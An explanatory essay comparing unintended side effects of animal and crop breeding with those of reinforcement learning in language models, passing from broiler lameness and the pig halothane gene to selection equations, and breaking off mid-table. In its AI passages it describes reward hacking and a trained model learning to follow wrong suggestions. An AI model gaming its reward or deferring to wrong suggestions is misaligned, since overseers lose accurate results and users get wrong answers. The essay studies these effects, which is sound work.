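# Unintended traits from artificial selection, and how to specify an objective that matches intent

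## How selection works and what counts as an unintended trait

In artificial selection, people choose which individuals will produce the next generation. The practice began with the domestication of livestock about 12,000 years ago, according to van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, a review of farm animal breeding. Engineers now apply much the same procedure to computer programs, including the language models that generate chatbots' text. People select on something they can measure, and other things often change along with it. One line of chickens bred for weight became compulsive eaters. A language model being trained to answer mathematics problems correctly began to mix English and Chinese in its working. Unintended traits are lasting changes like these, which selection produces and which the person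 selecting neither wanted nor foresaw.

### Selection in a flock of chickens

A long experiment at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, described by Yang, Zan and colleagues (2020) in *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*, clearly illustrates how selection works. Selection can only act on existing differences, which here came from a 1957 cross between seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens. At 56 days of age, the males of this founder flock averaged 878 grams and the females 708. In every generation afterwards, the experimenters weighed the birds at the same age and chose parents by that weight alone. They bred one line from the heavy birds and another from the light ones. From the 150 to 250 birds in a line, they took 8 males and 48 females as parents, and in later generations 14 males and 56 females.

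A bird's weight depends on feed, illness and luck as well as genes, so offspring only partly resemble their parents. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait due to additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and pass dependably from parent to offspring. Only that share responds to selection. If the heritability of weight were 0.3, parents 100 grams above the flock average would have offspring about 30 grams above it.

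Thirty grams is a small change, so the last step is to repeat the earlier ones. The Virginia experimenters raised one generation a year, hatched all its chicks on the same day and never altered the feed formula, so a change of diet is unlikely to explain the change in weight. Ka, Kerje and colleagues (2009) report in *Proviral integrations and expression of endogenous Avian leucosis virus* that after more than 45 generations, chicks at 56 days averaged 0.2 kilograms in the light line and 1.8 kilograms in the heavy line. The light line's average was about a quarter of the founders' weight, and the heavy line's was more than double it.

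Appetite had changed too. Ka and colleagues describe the heavy birds as compulsive eaters that accumulate fat, so their keepers ration their food from day 56 to prevent obesity-related illness. In the light line, between 2 and 20% of chicks die in their first weeks because they never start to eat. Nobody had selected for appetite. Presumably a chick that eats more tends to weigh more at 56 days, so by choosing heavy birds the experimenters also chose hungry ones.

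Commercial breeders follow the same logic but rank animals by an estimate of genetic potential, which can draw on relatives' records as well as the animal's own measurement. According to Groen Kennisnet's textbook chapter *Response to selection*, the response depends on the heritability of the trait, the amount of genetic variation in the population, the accuracy of the estimates and the proportion of animals that become parents.

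### The same steps in a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. It picks each one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning scores answers with a rule called the reward function and trains the model to make higher-scoring answers more probable.

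DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple example of selection. The company took a model that had learned only to continue text and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model generated 16 answers to each question, which supplied the variation. Fixed rules scored each one on whether the final answer matched the known solution or the code passed a set of tests. The rules also checked that the reasoning stood between the required markers, but its content did not affect the score.

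In training, the counterpart to choosing parents is a graded adjustment to the probability of each answer. For each of the 16 answers, the training program takes the score, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the result is positive, the answer scored above average, and the program shifts the model's parameters to make it more probable. If the result is negative, the program makes the answer less probable. If all 16 answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the question, just as a flock of genetically identical birds would not respond to selection. To keep each shift small, the program caps the gain from changing any single answer's probability in one update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

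The next round starts from the adjusted parameters, so it inherits the changes made in the previous one. Each step covered 512 answers to 32 questions, and DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats each question-answer pair as a member of a population that becomes more or less frequent after each update. From this it derives an expression for the change in the average level of any trait. The expression is the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection. But the equation holds for any process that makes some members of a population more common and others rarer, and the paper offers it as a way to account for a change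 that has happened, not to forecast one. A model also has no genes and does not mate, so the size of a side effect in chickens can't be used to estimate the size of one in a model.

### Goal and criterion

The goal is what the breeder or designer wants, whether or not anybody measures it. The criterion, also called a proxy, is the quantity that somebody does measure and uses to select or reward. Selection acts on the criterion only. (Breeding textbooks use "breeding goal" more narrowly, for the traits under selection.)

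Charles Darwin tells a story in *On the Origin of Species* that shows the difference between a breeder's goal and the criterion used to select for it. A Professor Wyman asked some farmers in Florida (Virginia in the 1872 edition, according to Darwin Online's collation) why all their pigs were black. They answered that the pigs ate a plant called paint-root, which made the hoofs of all but the black ones drop off, so they raised only the black piglets. The farmers' goal was pigs that would survive, and their criterion was colour, which they could check at a glance. If the story is true, and Darwin heard it second-hand, the criterion served them well wherever paint-root grew. On a farm without the plant, it would have made the pigs black without helping them survive.

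DeepSeek-AI's reward function matched its goal less well. The model's score rose as intended, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer. The reward did not depend on readability. For the model's successor, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but the company accepted the loss because it made the reasoning easier for people to read.

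That small loss is not an unintended trait, because the company measured it and chose to accept it. A surprising change that the developer welcomes is not one either. During the same training, the model's answers grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when going back over its own steps. The reward did not score length or rechecking, but DeepSeek-AI welcomed both as signs of better reasoning. An unintended trait also has to last. A hen that is thin because feed ran short will gain weight when the feed returns, but the light Virginia line passes its poor appetite to its chicks. In a model, the equivalent is a change in the parameters, which remains after training ends.

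### Four ways an unintended trait arises

Darwin wrote that anyone who keeps selecting for a peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the structure unintentionally, "owing to the mysterious laws of correlation". This wording is from the 1869 and 1872 editions of *On the Origin of Species*. According to Darwin Online, the four earlier editions have "the correlation of growth", which ties the effect more closely to how a body develops, and the first two have "unconsciously" instead of "unintentionally".

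Correlation, in Darwin's sense, explains the appetites of the Virginia chickens. When a trait varies together with the selection criterion, selecting on the criterion changes both. The best-known example is the floppy ears reported in silver foxes bred only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the machine learning version, in which a trait that the reward does not score rises or falls during training because it varies with what the training reinforces.

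A trait that everybody values can also decline because nobody measures it. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe how livestock breeders concentrated on traits that were easy to record, such as growth and yield, while fertility fell, most of all in dairy cattle. The genetic mechanism is often the same as in the chickens, since high milk yield and poor fertility tend to go together. But farmers had always needed fertile cows, so fertility was part of the goal even though it was missing from the selection criterion. That made its decline easier to foresee than the changes in the foxes' ears.

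Sometimes selection meets its criterion in a way that defeats the purpose. Breeders at the University of Illinois have selected maize for protein since 1896, and *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that protein rose from 8–12% to 32% after 100 generations. The selection was very successful at raising protein but disappointing as a way to get more nourishing grain. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* reports that the added protein consists mainly of zeins, storage proteins that lack lysine, an amino acid that people and livestock must get from food, and that the high-protein strain has a lower relative lysine content than normal maize. In machine training, scoring well on the reward function in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

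People may also select for a trait without knowing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style. OpenAI had not known that the reward also favored mentions of these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward scored answers containing them higher than answers to the same problem without them.

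These four cases are not always clearly separate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggestion attached to each question, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, ran each version three times, and then tested the models with suggestions that were always wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong suggestions in the test. When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect at the end of training.

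They present this as trait hitchhiking because the reward made no reference to suggestions. That is debatable, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and the suggestions were right half the time, so copying them earned more reward than guessing. Copying therefore looks much like an unwanted way of meeting the criterion. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If a trait is merely selected alongside the criterion, a designer can measure and penalize it, as Soubki and colleagues propose in general for undesirable traits. If the trait itself earns the reward, it is better to change the task so that it no longer does, in this case by making the suggestions no better than chance.

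### The order of decisions

*Improving animal well-being through genetic selection* (Muir and Craig, 1998) reviews how breeders might adapt laying hens to life in cages. It reports a strain, selected for rate of lay and longevity by a method based on kinship, that pecks far less and lays as well as before. A breeder setting up such a programme must choose at least three things: the trait to select for, the environment in which to select, and the unit of selection, which is the individual, family or group that the breeder keeps or discards as a whole. It makes sense to take them in that order, because a breeder can't choose a suitable environment before knowing what to measure in it, and the black pigs show how much a criterion can depend on where the animals live.

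The same order works for objectives in general, with some additional steps. After listing the traits, a designer needs to predict what else will change with them and decide how to weight them against each other. If no rule can score a quality, as with helpfulness in a chatbot, the criterion has to come from human judgement, which introduces its own errors. When choosing the environment, the designer also has to look for unintended pressures and easy ways to meet the criterion. After choosing the unit of selection, the designer has to decide how hard to select, because a criterion that works under mild selection can fail under strong selection. Side effects will still occur, and the designer has to establish that selection caused them before trying to breed or train them out.

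## Deciding which traits to measure

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are probably the best-documented case of what happens to traits that a selection criterion leaves out. Early breeders had limited statistical tools, so they concentrated on traits that were valuable, easy to measure and highly heritable. These were body weight, feed intake, meat yield and feed conversion ratio (grams of feed eaten per gram of weight gained), and did not include the ability to walk properly.

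### Selecting chickens for growth

The University of Alberta keeps two strains of meat chicken, representing the birds of 1957 and 1978, that nobody has selectively bred for decades. Its researchers raised 180 chicks of each strain alongside 180 chicks of the 2005 version of Ross 308, a commercial strain. After 56 days, the 1957 birds averaged 905 grams, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. All three strains had the same kind of pen and the same feed, so the differences are mostly genetic. The feed followed the recommendations for Ross 308, which may have given the modern birds a small advantage.

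Selection also achieved its aims for feed conversion and breast muscle. Over the first 42 days, the 1957 birds used 2.88 grams of feed for each gram of gain, including some feed they spilled, while the 1978 birds used 1.90 and the 2005 birds 1.67. Between 1957 and 2005, the largest breast muscle's share of the body rose by 79% in males and 85% in females.

Other traits changed too, and which ones depended on the criterion. The heavy Virginia chickens, selected on weight alone, accumulate fat. In the Alberta experiment, the 1978 birds had more abdominal fat than the 1957 birds at the same carcass weight, but the 2005 birds had less than the 1978 birds, probably because breeders were also selecting for feed conversion. Fat contains about 9.2 kilocalories per gram and protein about 4.1, and the rest of lean meat is mostly water, so a bird that puts on fat needs more feed to gain the same weight.

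*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment that compared the two criteria directly, with one line selected for weight at six weeks and another for low feed conversion. Neither line was selected for bone traits. Among males, 28% of the first line and 3% of the second had severe tibial dyschondroplasia, a disorder in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone. Mortality was 7.4% in the first line and 2.0% in the second.

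By the 2000s many commercial broilers walked badly. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues sent trained veterinarians to 176 flocks belonging to five companies, which together produced more than half of Britain's broilers. The veterinarians scored about 51,000 birds shortly before slaughter, from 0 for a normal gait to 5 for a bird that could not stand. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% scored 3 or worse and 3.3% could hardly walk. The national figure was probably higher, because the five companies had volunteered, two others had declined, and farms had a policy of culling severely lame birds before the veterinarians arrived.

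A score of 3 matters because birds at that level can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* summarizes the evidence: lame birds chose feed containing a painkiller and walked better after treatment.

Farmers slaughter broilers at five or six weeks, but the parents must live long enough to breed, and they carry the same genes for growth and appetite. Rauw and colleagues report that overweight breeding hens are less fertile and that keepers routinely hold their weight down. Keepers do this by giving hungry birds less feed than they want.

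Experiments on the Virginia lines suggest how strong the hunger is. On the chicks' first day of life, researchers could force-feed light-line chicks 150% more than they ate by choice. They could not overfeed heavy-line chicks, apparently because those chicks were already eating as much as their guts would hold. Damage to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps end a meal, made light-line hens obese but had no such effect on heavy-line hens, perhaps because selection had already impaired their mechanism for ending meals. A breeder who weighs birds at six weeks has no reason to notice any of this, because a large appetite at that age looks like good growth.

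Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. According to Rauw and colleagues, breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight. It also removed a natural limit on weight, because males too heavy to mate would otherwise have left no offspring.

### A toxic potato and a less sweet tomato

Crop breeders face the same difficulty, sometimes over a single chemical. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 for making crisps. It had a high dry-matter content and fried to a pale colour. Its ancestors included a wild South American potato, *Solanum chacoense*. All potatoes make glycoalkaloids, bitter toxins that protect the plant from pests and are not destroyed by frying. They can cause vomiting in people, or worse in large doses.

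*Glycoalkaloid content of B5141-6 potatoes* (Zitnak and Johnston, 1970) reported that Lenape, identified by its breeding number, contained unusually high levels of toxic glycoalkaloids, often above 20 milligrams per 100 grams, now a widely used safety limit. The variety's sponsors withdrew it that year. Breeders had learned to look for the toxin, and they kept using Lenape as a parent. One of its offspring, Atlantic, became a leading American crisping potato. Breeders could evidently keep the good frying quality without dangerous levels of toxin, but only once they were measuring both.

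For about 70 years, tomato breeders favoured a mutation called *uniform ripening*. Unripe tomatoes normally have dark green shoulders, but those with the mutation are pale green all over and redden evenly, so growers can more easily see when to pick them. In *Uniform ripening Encodes a Golden 2-like Transcription Factor Regulating Tomato Fruit Chloroplast Development* (2012), Powell and colleagues identified the gene that the mutation disables. This gene promotes the growth of chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, in the unripe fruit. Without it, the fruit makes less sugar of its own and contains less when ripe. Most of a tomato's sugar comes from the leaves, so the mutation can only partly explain why many shop tomatoes taste bland.

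A laboratory test on a few tubers would have exposed the potato's fault before release. The tomato's fault was harder to catch because breeders selected the fruit for its colour, and the fault was in its flavour. To find it, they would have had to taste or analyse ripe fruit from otherwise similar plants with and without the mutation.

### The resource-allocation explanation

Rauw and colleagues drew on more than 100 references about broilers, pigs and dairy cows, and found the clearest side effects in broilers. Breeders had selected broilers almost entirely for body weight, intensely and over short generations. Selection in pigs and cattle had been milder and covered more traits, and the evidence of side effects was more mixed. Even so, in one experiment 41.5% of boars from a line selected for rapid lean growth had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars. In dairy cattle,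 several studies linked high milk yield to poorer fertility.

Rauw and colleagues explain these effects with a theory that Goddard and Beilharz proposed in 1977. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for growth or milk it cannot also use to fight infection or repair tissue. The total it uses is the sum of what each process uses, but the benefits of these processes can multiply. For example, a sow's lifetime output is the number of her litters multiplied by their average size.

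Suppose a sow has ten units of resources to divide between the number of litters she has and the size of each litter (the numbers are invented). Each litter takes one unit, and so does each piglet in the average litter. If she divides the units equally, she has five litters of five, or 25 piglets. If she puts nine units into litter size, she has one litter of nine. Natural selection would favour the equal division, but a breeder who counted only the piglets in a single litter would favour the litter of nine, and the sow's lifetime output would fall. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to be the first to lose resources in this way.

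Dairy cows provide fairly direct evidence of such a transfer. Early in lactation, a high-yielding cow usually needs more energy than she eats, and she makes up the difference from her body reserves. In one comparison, cows giving more than 12,000 kilograms of milk lost 0.64 points on a five-point scale of fatness, while those giving less than 6,000 lost 0.38.

Broilers are harder to fit into the theory, because they can eat as much as they like and selection has made them eat more. When a bird eats more, two traits that depend on feed can both increase. Something other than feed must therefore be scarce, and oxygen is a good candidate. Rauw and colleagues suggest that fast growth can require more oxygen than the heart and lungs deliver, which leads to heart failure and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen.

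The dissections in Alberta give some idea of how this could happen. In all three strains, heart weight rose more slowly than carcass weight, roughly in proportion to carcass weight to the power of 0.75. On that curve, a carcass four times as heavy has a heart only about 2.8 times as heavy. The researchers found no significant difference between the 1957 and 2005 curves. Breeders produced much larger birds, which have proportionally smaller hearts, but they may not have made the heart any smaller for a bird of a given size.

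The theory is more useful for suggesting what to measure than for predicting how much it will change. It does not identify the scarce resource in advance, and Rauw and colleagues called for research to quantify the theory. It also does not explain every side effect. Lenape's toxins most likely came from its wild ancestor, and the tomato mutation reduced the fruit's sugar production rather than diverting sugar elsewhere.

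### Genes, feed and housing

One objection is that farmers, not breeders, cause much of the harm. A broiler in a crowded shed under nearly constant light might walk badly whatever its genes. The British survey supports this objection. At the first visits, 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or worse, compared with 22.7 to 29.7% at each of the other four. Individual flocks varied even more than companies did.

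Knowles and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on a flock's average score. Most of the birds came from two large breeding companies. Switching a flock entirely from the worse breed to the better one was associated with an improvement of 0.24 points. Three more hours of darkness a day and slaughter five days earlier were each associated with about the same improvement. Matching it with more space would mean cutting the stocking density by 18.5 kilograms per square metre, more than half the average density. These associations come from a survey, so they don't prove what would happen if a farmer made the changes. Both breeds were also modern and fast-growing, so the gap between them doesn't measure the full effect of fifty years of selection.

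However, most of the husbandry that helped seems to have worked by slowing growth. Dark periods slow growth because birds eat little or nothing in the dark. Birds fed whole wheat or crumbling pellets also tended to walk better, probably because they digest whole wheat more slowly and eat less of a dusty feed. Genes and husbandry are therefore compatible explanations, since selection produced a bird that can grow very fast, and a farmer can protect its legs partly by slowing its growth.

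A more direct test is to give fast-growing birds better housing and compare them with a slower-growing strain. Mocz, Boulangé and colleagues (2026), in *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access*, ran this test in France, with four pens of 1,350 birds for each treatment. Some Ross 308 birds had a platform, a perch, a dust bath and other additions indoors, and others had access to a covered veranda. Redbro birds, which grow about 49 grams a day compared with 61 for Ross 308, had little more than a bale of alfalfa and a pecking block. The Redbro birds walked better than either group of Ross 308, which suggests that better housing did not make up for the difference between the strains. The trial can't show how much the housing helped the Ross 308 birds, because none were kept in plain pens.

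Slower growth does not improve every trait. AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, followed 33 commercial flocks in Denmark and examined 2,508 dead birds. From the age of seven days until slaughter, 2.17% of the slower-growing Rustic Gold birds died, compared with 2.31% of Ross 308 birds at a low stocking density and 1.92% at a high one. These differences were not statistically significant. The causes of death differed somewhat. About 34% of the dead Ross 308 birds had a dilated heart, compared with 20% of the dead Rustic Gold birds, but kidney disease was more common in the Rustic Gold. The two strains lived on different farms and the Rustic Gold lived a week longer, so strain may not explain all of these differences.

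Mocz and colleagues also found no difference in mortality between their treatments. A company that recorded only deaths would have seen no benefit from the slower strain in either country and would have missed the better walking in France. Walking is also an incomplete measure of leg health. In *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, slower-growing birds walked better and had less foot inflammation than fast-growing ones, but had more abnormalities in the growth plates of their bones. *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal biomechanical imbalance* reports a back-muscle disease that was most common in a fast-growing strain and absent from a slow-growing one.

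Huber (2024), in *Welfare in farm animals from an animal-centred point of view*, makes a stronger claim about genetics, that feeding and management cannot compensate for a body that has grown out of proportion to its heart and lungs. That goes too far for walking, given how much better one British company did than the rest. It could be closer to the truth for wooden breast, a disease that hardens the muscle breeders worked to enlarge. But the rates Huber cites range from 15.7% of birds in a Lithuanian study to mild or moderate disease in 96% of breast fillets in a Canadian one. Much of that spread may come from how each study counted mild cases, so the figures don't show how much feeding and management matter.

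Slower growth is also expensive. AL-Saeedi and colleagues estimate that a Danish shed of Rustic Gold produces about 75% as much as one of densely stocked Ross 308, while the birds eat 12% more feed. This helps explain why caring about walking or heart function was not enough to make breeders add them to the criterion.

### When an optimizer's objective leaves something out

In the machine learning paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the resource argument precise. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which a person wants more of. The designer's objective rewards some of these attributes and omits the others. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so raising one while holding the rest constant uses up some of it. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. An optimizer then raises the objective as far as it can.

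Under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. To see why, suppose the optimizer has stopped while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would not reduce the score, because the objective does not include it, and would free some of the shared resource. The optimizer could then raise the score by using that resource to increase an attribute that the objective rewards. This contradicts the assumption that it had stopped, because it stops only at the best available score.

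In the sow example, an optimizer rewarded only for litter size would put all ten units into litter size and none into number of litters, so the sow would produce no piglets. The early results might still look good. If she began with five litters of three and two spare units, spending the spare units on litter size would raise her total from 15 piglets to 25. The total would then fall as units were moved from number of litters to litter size.

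Animal breeding does not fully meet these assumptions. Breeders can run out of useful genetic variation, and they can't breed from animals that die young, so omitted traits seldom reach their minimum. An omitted trait can improve if it supports a selected one. For example, broilers' livers became heavier relative to their bodies between 1957 and 2005, presumably because a fast-growing bird needs a larger liver.

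Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The optimizer can be made to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or people can revise the objective repeatedly during optimization. But people can hold an attribute steady only if they know it exists, and can revise the objective in time only if they notice what is going wrong. Rauw and colleagues similarly recommended widening the breeding goal for livestock to include health and a long productive life, and accepting slower gains in output.

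Evidence from language models since 2025 supports the warning more than the exact prediction. Readability did suffer when DeepSeek-AI's reward left it out, and performance fell slightly when the company began to reward it, as one would expect if readability and performance competed. But the answers grew longer, although the reward left out length too, and the habit of following suggestions that Soubki and colleagues studied could strengthen or weaken, depending on the training questions. Nothing in the reward directly controls a trait that is left out, so the trait will not necessarily decline.

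### Drawing up the list

A designer can begin by following the animal, crop or program through its whole life and asking which qualities it needs at each stage to avoid being rejected. For a broiler this includes the longer lives of its parents, and for a potato it includes being eaten as crisps. The next step is to ask what resources each quality might share with the proposed criterion, such as energy, oxygen or time to develop. The designer can also look for qualities that depend on routine support. For example, artificial insemination hides the turkey's inability to mate, and rationing feed masks the effect a broiler hen's appetite would have on her fertility.

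Breeders usually can't select on every trait on the list, but they can record traits they don't select on. If they start recording before selection begins, they can see whether a trait is changing. How much to spend on recording each trait depends on what it costs to measure and when it becomes visible.

- **Cheap to record:** weight, yield, deaths, or the share of a model's words that are in the right language. Growth traits are also fairly heritable, as van Marle-Köster and Visser point out, so they respond quickly and the programme appears to be doing well. For each cheap measure, ask which quality it is standing in for and whether the two could come apart, as deaths and walking ability did in the French trial.

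- **Costly to record:** gait, bone strength, disease resistance, toxin content, or how clearly a model explains itself. Measure these in a sample if measuring them in every candidate is too expensive. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, recommend genomic selection for such traits. Breeders record the trait in some animals, find out which DNA markers go with it, and use the markers to estimate it in the rest.

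- **Visible only late or in use:** the fertility and hunger of breeding stock, the sweetness of ripe fruit, or behaviour in company. Muir and colleagues describe a line of laying hens that a company had selected for about 20 years on egg production in single-bird cages. Alone, these hens laid more than hens from an earlier sample of the same line. In cages of 12, with untrimmed beaks and full light, 89% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, against 54% of the earlier sample. Before releasing a new line or model, keep some of it for a full working life under the conditions in which people will actually use it.

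## Predicting how unselected traits will change

Before selection begins, a breeder who has listed the traits to watch can use geneticists' formulas to estimate how far each one will change. The inputs are how heritable each trait is, how widely it varies, and how strongly it is genetically correlated with the selection criterion.

### The breeder's equation

Heritability, written h², is the variance of animals' additive genetic values divided by the total variance of the trait. Breeders can estimate it by plotting the average of each set of offspring against the average of their parents. The slope of the best-fitting line is the heritability, provided parents and offspring don't also share good or bad conditions.

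A heritability estimate applies to one population in one environment. If a farmer starts giving every animal the same feed, less of the variation comes from feeding, so heritability rises even though no genes have changed. Heritability also differs greatly between traits. Fertility in farm animals often has a heritability below 0.1, while *Balancing selection at a premature stop mutation in the myostatin gene* cites an estimate of 0.45 for leg weakness in Landrace pigs.

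The breeder's equation uses heritability to predict the change in the selected trait:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. R, the response, is the difference between the next generation's average and the present generation's.

To compare traits that have different units, breeders divide S by the trait's standard deviation, σ. The result is the selection intensity, i, and the equation becomes R = i × h² × σ. Choosing the best fifth of a large population gives an intensity of about 1.4 if the trait has a bell-shaped distribution.

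### Genetic correlation and the correlated response

A genetic correlation is the degree to which the genetic values of two traits vary together in a population, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can differ from the correlation a farmer sees. Cows on a well-run farm may give more milk and also conceive more easily than cows on a badly run one, so the two traits appear to rise together even if the genes that raise milk yield also lower fertility. To estimate the genetic correlation, a breeder has to compare relatives, for example by checking whether the bulls whose daughters give the most milk also have the least fertile daughters.

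In a hypothetical herd, yield has a heritability of 0.3, fertility has a heritability of 0.05, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.3. If the breeder selects on yield alone, with an intensity of 1.4, yield rises by 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 standard deviations per generation.

The effect on fertility takes three steps to work out. The chosen parents are 1.4 standard deviations above average in yield, but only part of that advantage is genetic. Their genetic advantage is the intensity times the square root of heritability, or 1.4 × 0.55 = 0.77 genetic standard deviations. Multiplying this by the genetic correlation puts their genetic value for fertility 0.23 genetic standard deviations below average. Fertility has a heritability of 0.05, so its genetic standard deviation is √0.05 = 0.22 times the standard deviation that a farmer would measure. The offspring are therefore about 0.23 × 0.22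 = 0.05 measured standard deviations less fertile than the previous generation.

The general formula for this correlated response, where 1 is the selected trait and 2 is the other, is:

CR₂ = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and r is the genetic correlation.

A fall of 0.05 standard deviations in one generation is hard to detect. If the breeder measures fertility in 1,000 animals each generation, the standard error of the difference between two generations is about 0.045, nearly as large as the fall. But if the heritabilities and the correlation stay the same, fertility falls by about one standard deviation in 20 generations. The average animal would then be less fertile than about 84% of the original herd.

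Low heritability protects fertility less than one might expect. Selecting on fertility alone at the same intensity would raise it by only 0.07 standard deviations a generation, and the accidental loss is almost three-quarters as large.

The genetic correlation is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because estimating it takes records on many related animals. The loss over 20 generations would be about a third of a standard deviation if the true correlation in this herd were −0.1, and 1.7 standard deviations if it were −0.5. A breeder should therefore calculate the loss for a range of correlations before deciding that the loss is small enough to ignore.

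### Several traits at once

Most breeders select on more than one trait, and each of them can affect all the others. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published a form of the equation that handles any number of traits:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the list of changes in the trait averages. β is a list of selection gradients, each of which measures how strongly selection acts on one trait while the others are held constant. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. The genetic covariance of two traits is their genetic correlation multiplied by their two genetic standard deviations. In the invented herd, this is −0.3 × 0.55 × 0.22, or about −0.036.

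Multiplying each gradient by the matching entry in a trait's row of the table, then adding the results, gives the change in that trait. In the herd, the gradient is 1.4 for yield and zero for fertility. Fertility therefore changes by 1.4 × −0.037, the same fall of 0.05 as before.

The matrix form is more useful when two selected traits affect a third in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that body fat in a flock of broilers has a genetic covariance of 0.10 with weight and −0.15 with feed efficiency. Selecting on weight alone with a gradient of 1 makes the birds fatter by 0.10 standard deviations a generation. If the breeder adds an equal gradient on feed efficiency, fat falls by 0.05 instead. Something like this probably happened to commercial broilers, which became fatter between 1957 and 1978 and leaner by 2005.

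### A prediction that failed in beetles

Guesses from physiology about which traits will change together need to be checked by measurement. Matsumura, Hosken and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior, behavioral syndromes, and metabolism*, tested one such guess in the red flour beetle, which may feign death by lying still when touched. Beetles that feign death for longer also tend to move less, so one might expect them to have a lower metabolic rate. Other researchers had found that association in a related species.

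The experimenters bred two lines for long death-feigning and two for short. In each generation, they touched 100 males and 100 females from each line with a stick, timed how long each lay still, and bred from the 10 most extreme of each sex. They continued for more than 40 generations. As expected, beetles from the short-feigning lines were more active, breaking an infrared beam more often over 24 hours. But the long- and short-feigning lines did not differ significantly in metabolic rate, which the experimenters measured from the carbon dioxide that pupae and adults gave off.

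This suggests that death-feigning has a genetic correlation with activity and little or none with metabolic rate. The experiment would probably have revealed a strong correlation but could have missed a weak one. Each line had only 20 parents a generation, so chance could also have changed its traits, and with only two lines in each direction, such changes may not have averaged out.

### Pleiotropy and linkage

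Two traits can be genetically correlated through pleiotropy, where one gene affects both, or through linkage, where the genes that affect them lie close together on a chromosome, so parents usually pass them on together. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, and an exchange between two linked genes separates them.

How long an association lasts depends on how often such exchanges happen. If two genes are on different chromosomes, random mating halves the association between their variants every generation, so only about 0.1% remains after 10 generations. If the genes are so close that they separate in only 1% of eggs and sperm, about two-thirds remains after 40 generations. Matsumura and colleagues argue that pleiotropy or tight linkage must connect death-feigning and activity, because their association has lasted through many generations of selection.

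With linkage, a breeder can look for the rare animal in which the good variant has separated from the bad one. No such animal exists when the cause is pleiotropy, because the same variant produces both the good and bad effects.

### The pig stress gene

In pigs, one variant of the *RYR1* gene leads to leaner carcasses and fatal reactions to stress. The gene contains the instructions for a channel that releases calcium inside muscle cells. According to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*, the variant differs from the normal gene by a single letter of DNA, which changes one amino acid in the channel. Under stress, the altered channel releases calcium uncontrollably and the muscle's metabolism speeds up. The pig overheats and may die. The anaesthetic halothane triggers the same reaction, so many papers call *RYR1* the halothane gene.

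The variant entered commercial herds through boars of the Piétrain breed, which breeders used to reduce back fat and increase lean meat. *Identification of a mutation in porcine ryanodine receptor associated with malignant hyperthermia* (Fujii, Otsu and Zorzato, 1991) reported the same mutation in five lean, heavily muscled breeds. The surrounding DNA suggested that all five had inherited it from a common source.

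A pig can carry the variant in neither, one or both of its two copies of the gene. *Meta-analysis of the effect of the halothane gene* (Salmi, Trefan and colleagues, 2010) combined results from 23 publications covering 3,530 pigs to estimate how the variant affects leanness and drip loss, the share of its weight that a piece of meat loses as fluid in storage.

Two other groups estimated the halothane gene's effect on deaths before slaughter. Murray and Johnson (1998), in *Impact of the halothane gene on muscle quality and pre-slaughter deaths*, tested 401 pigs that arrived dead or dying at packing plants in Western Canada and compared them with 1,006 from the ordinary slaughter line. Fàbrega, Diestre and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of the Halothane Gene on Pre-Slaughter Mortality*, tested 107 pigs that died on the way to two Spanish abattoirs or while waiting there.

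| Copies of the variant | Lean meat (Salmi and colleagues) | Drip loss (Salmi and colleagues) | Deaths in Canada (Murray and Johnson) | Deaths in Spain (Fàbrega and colleagues) |
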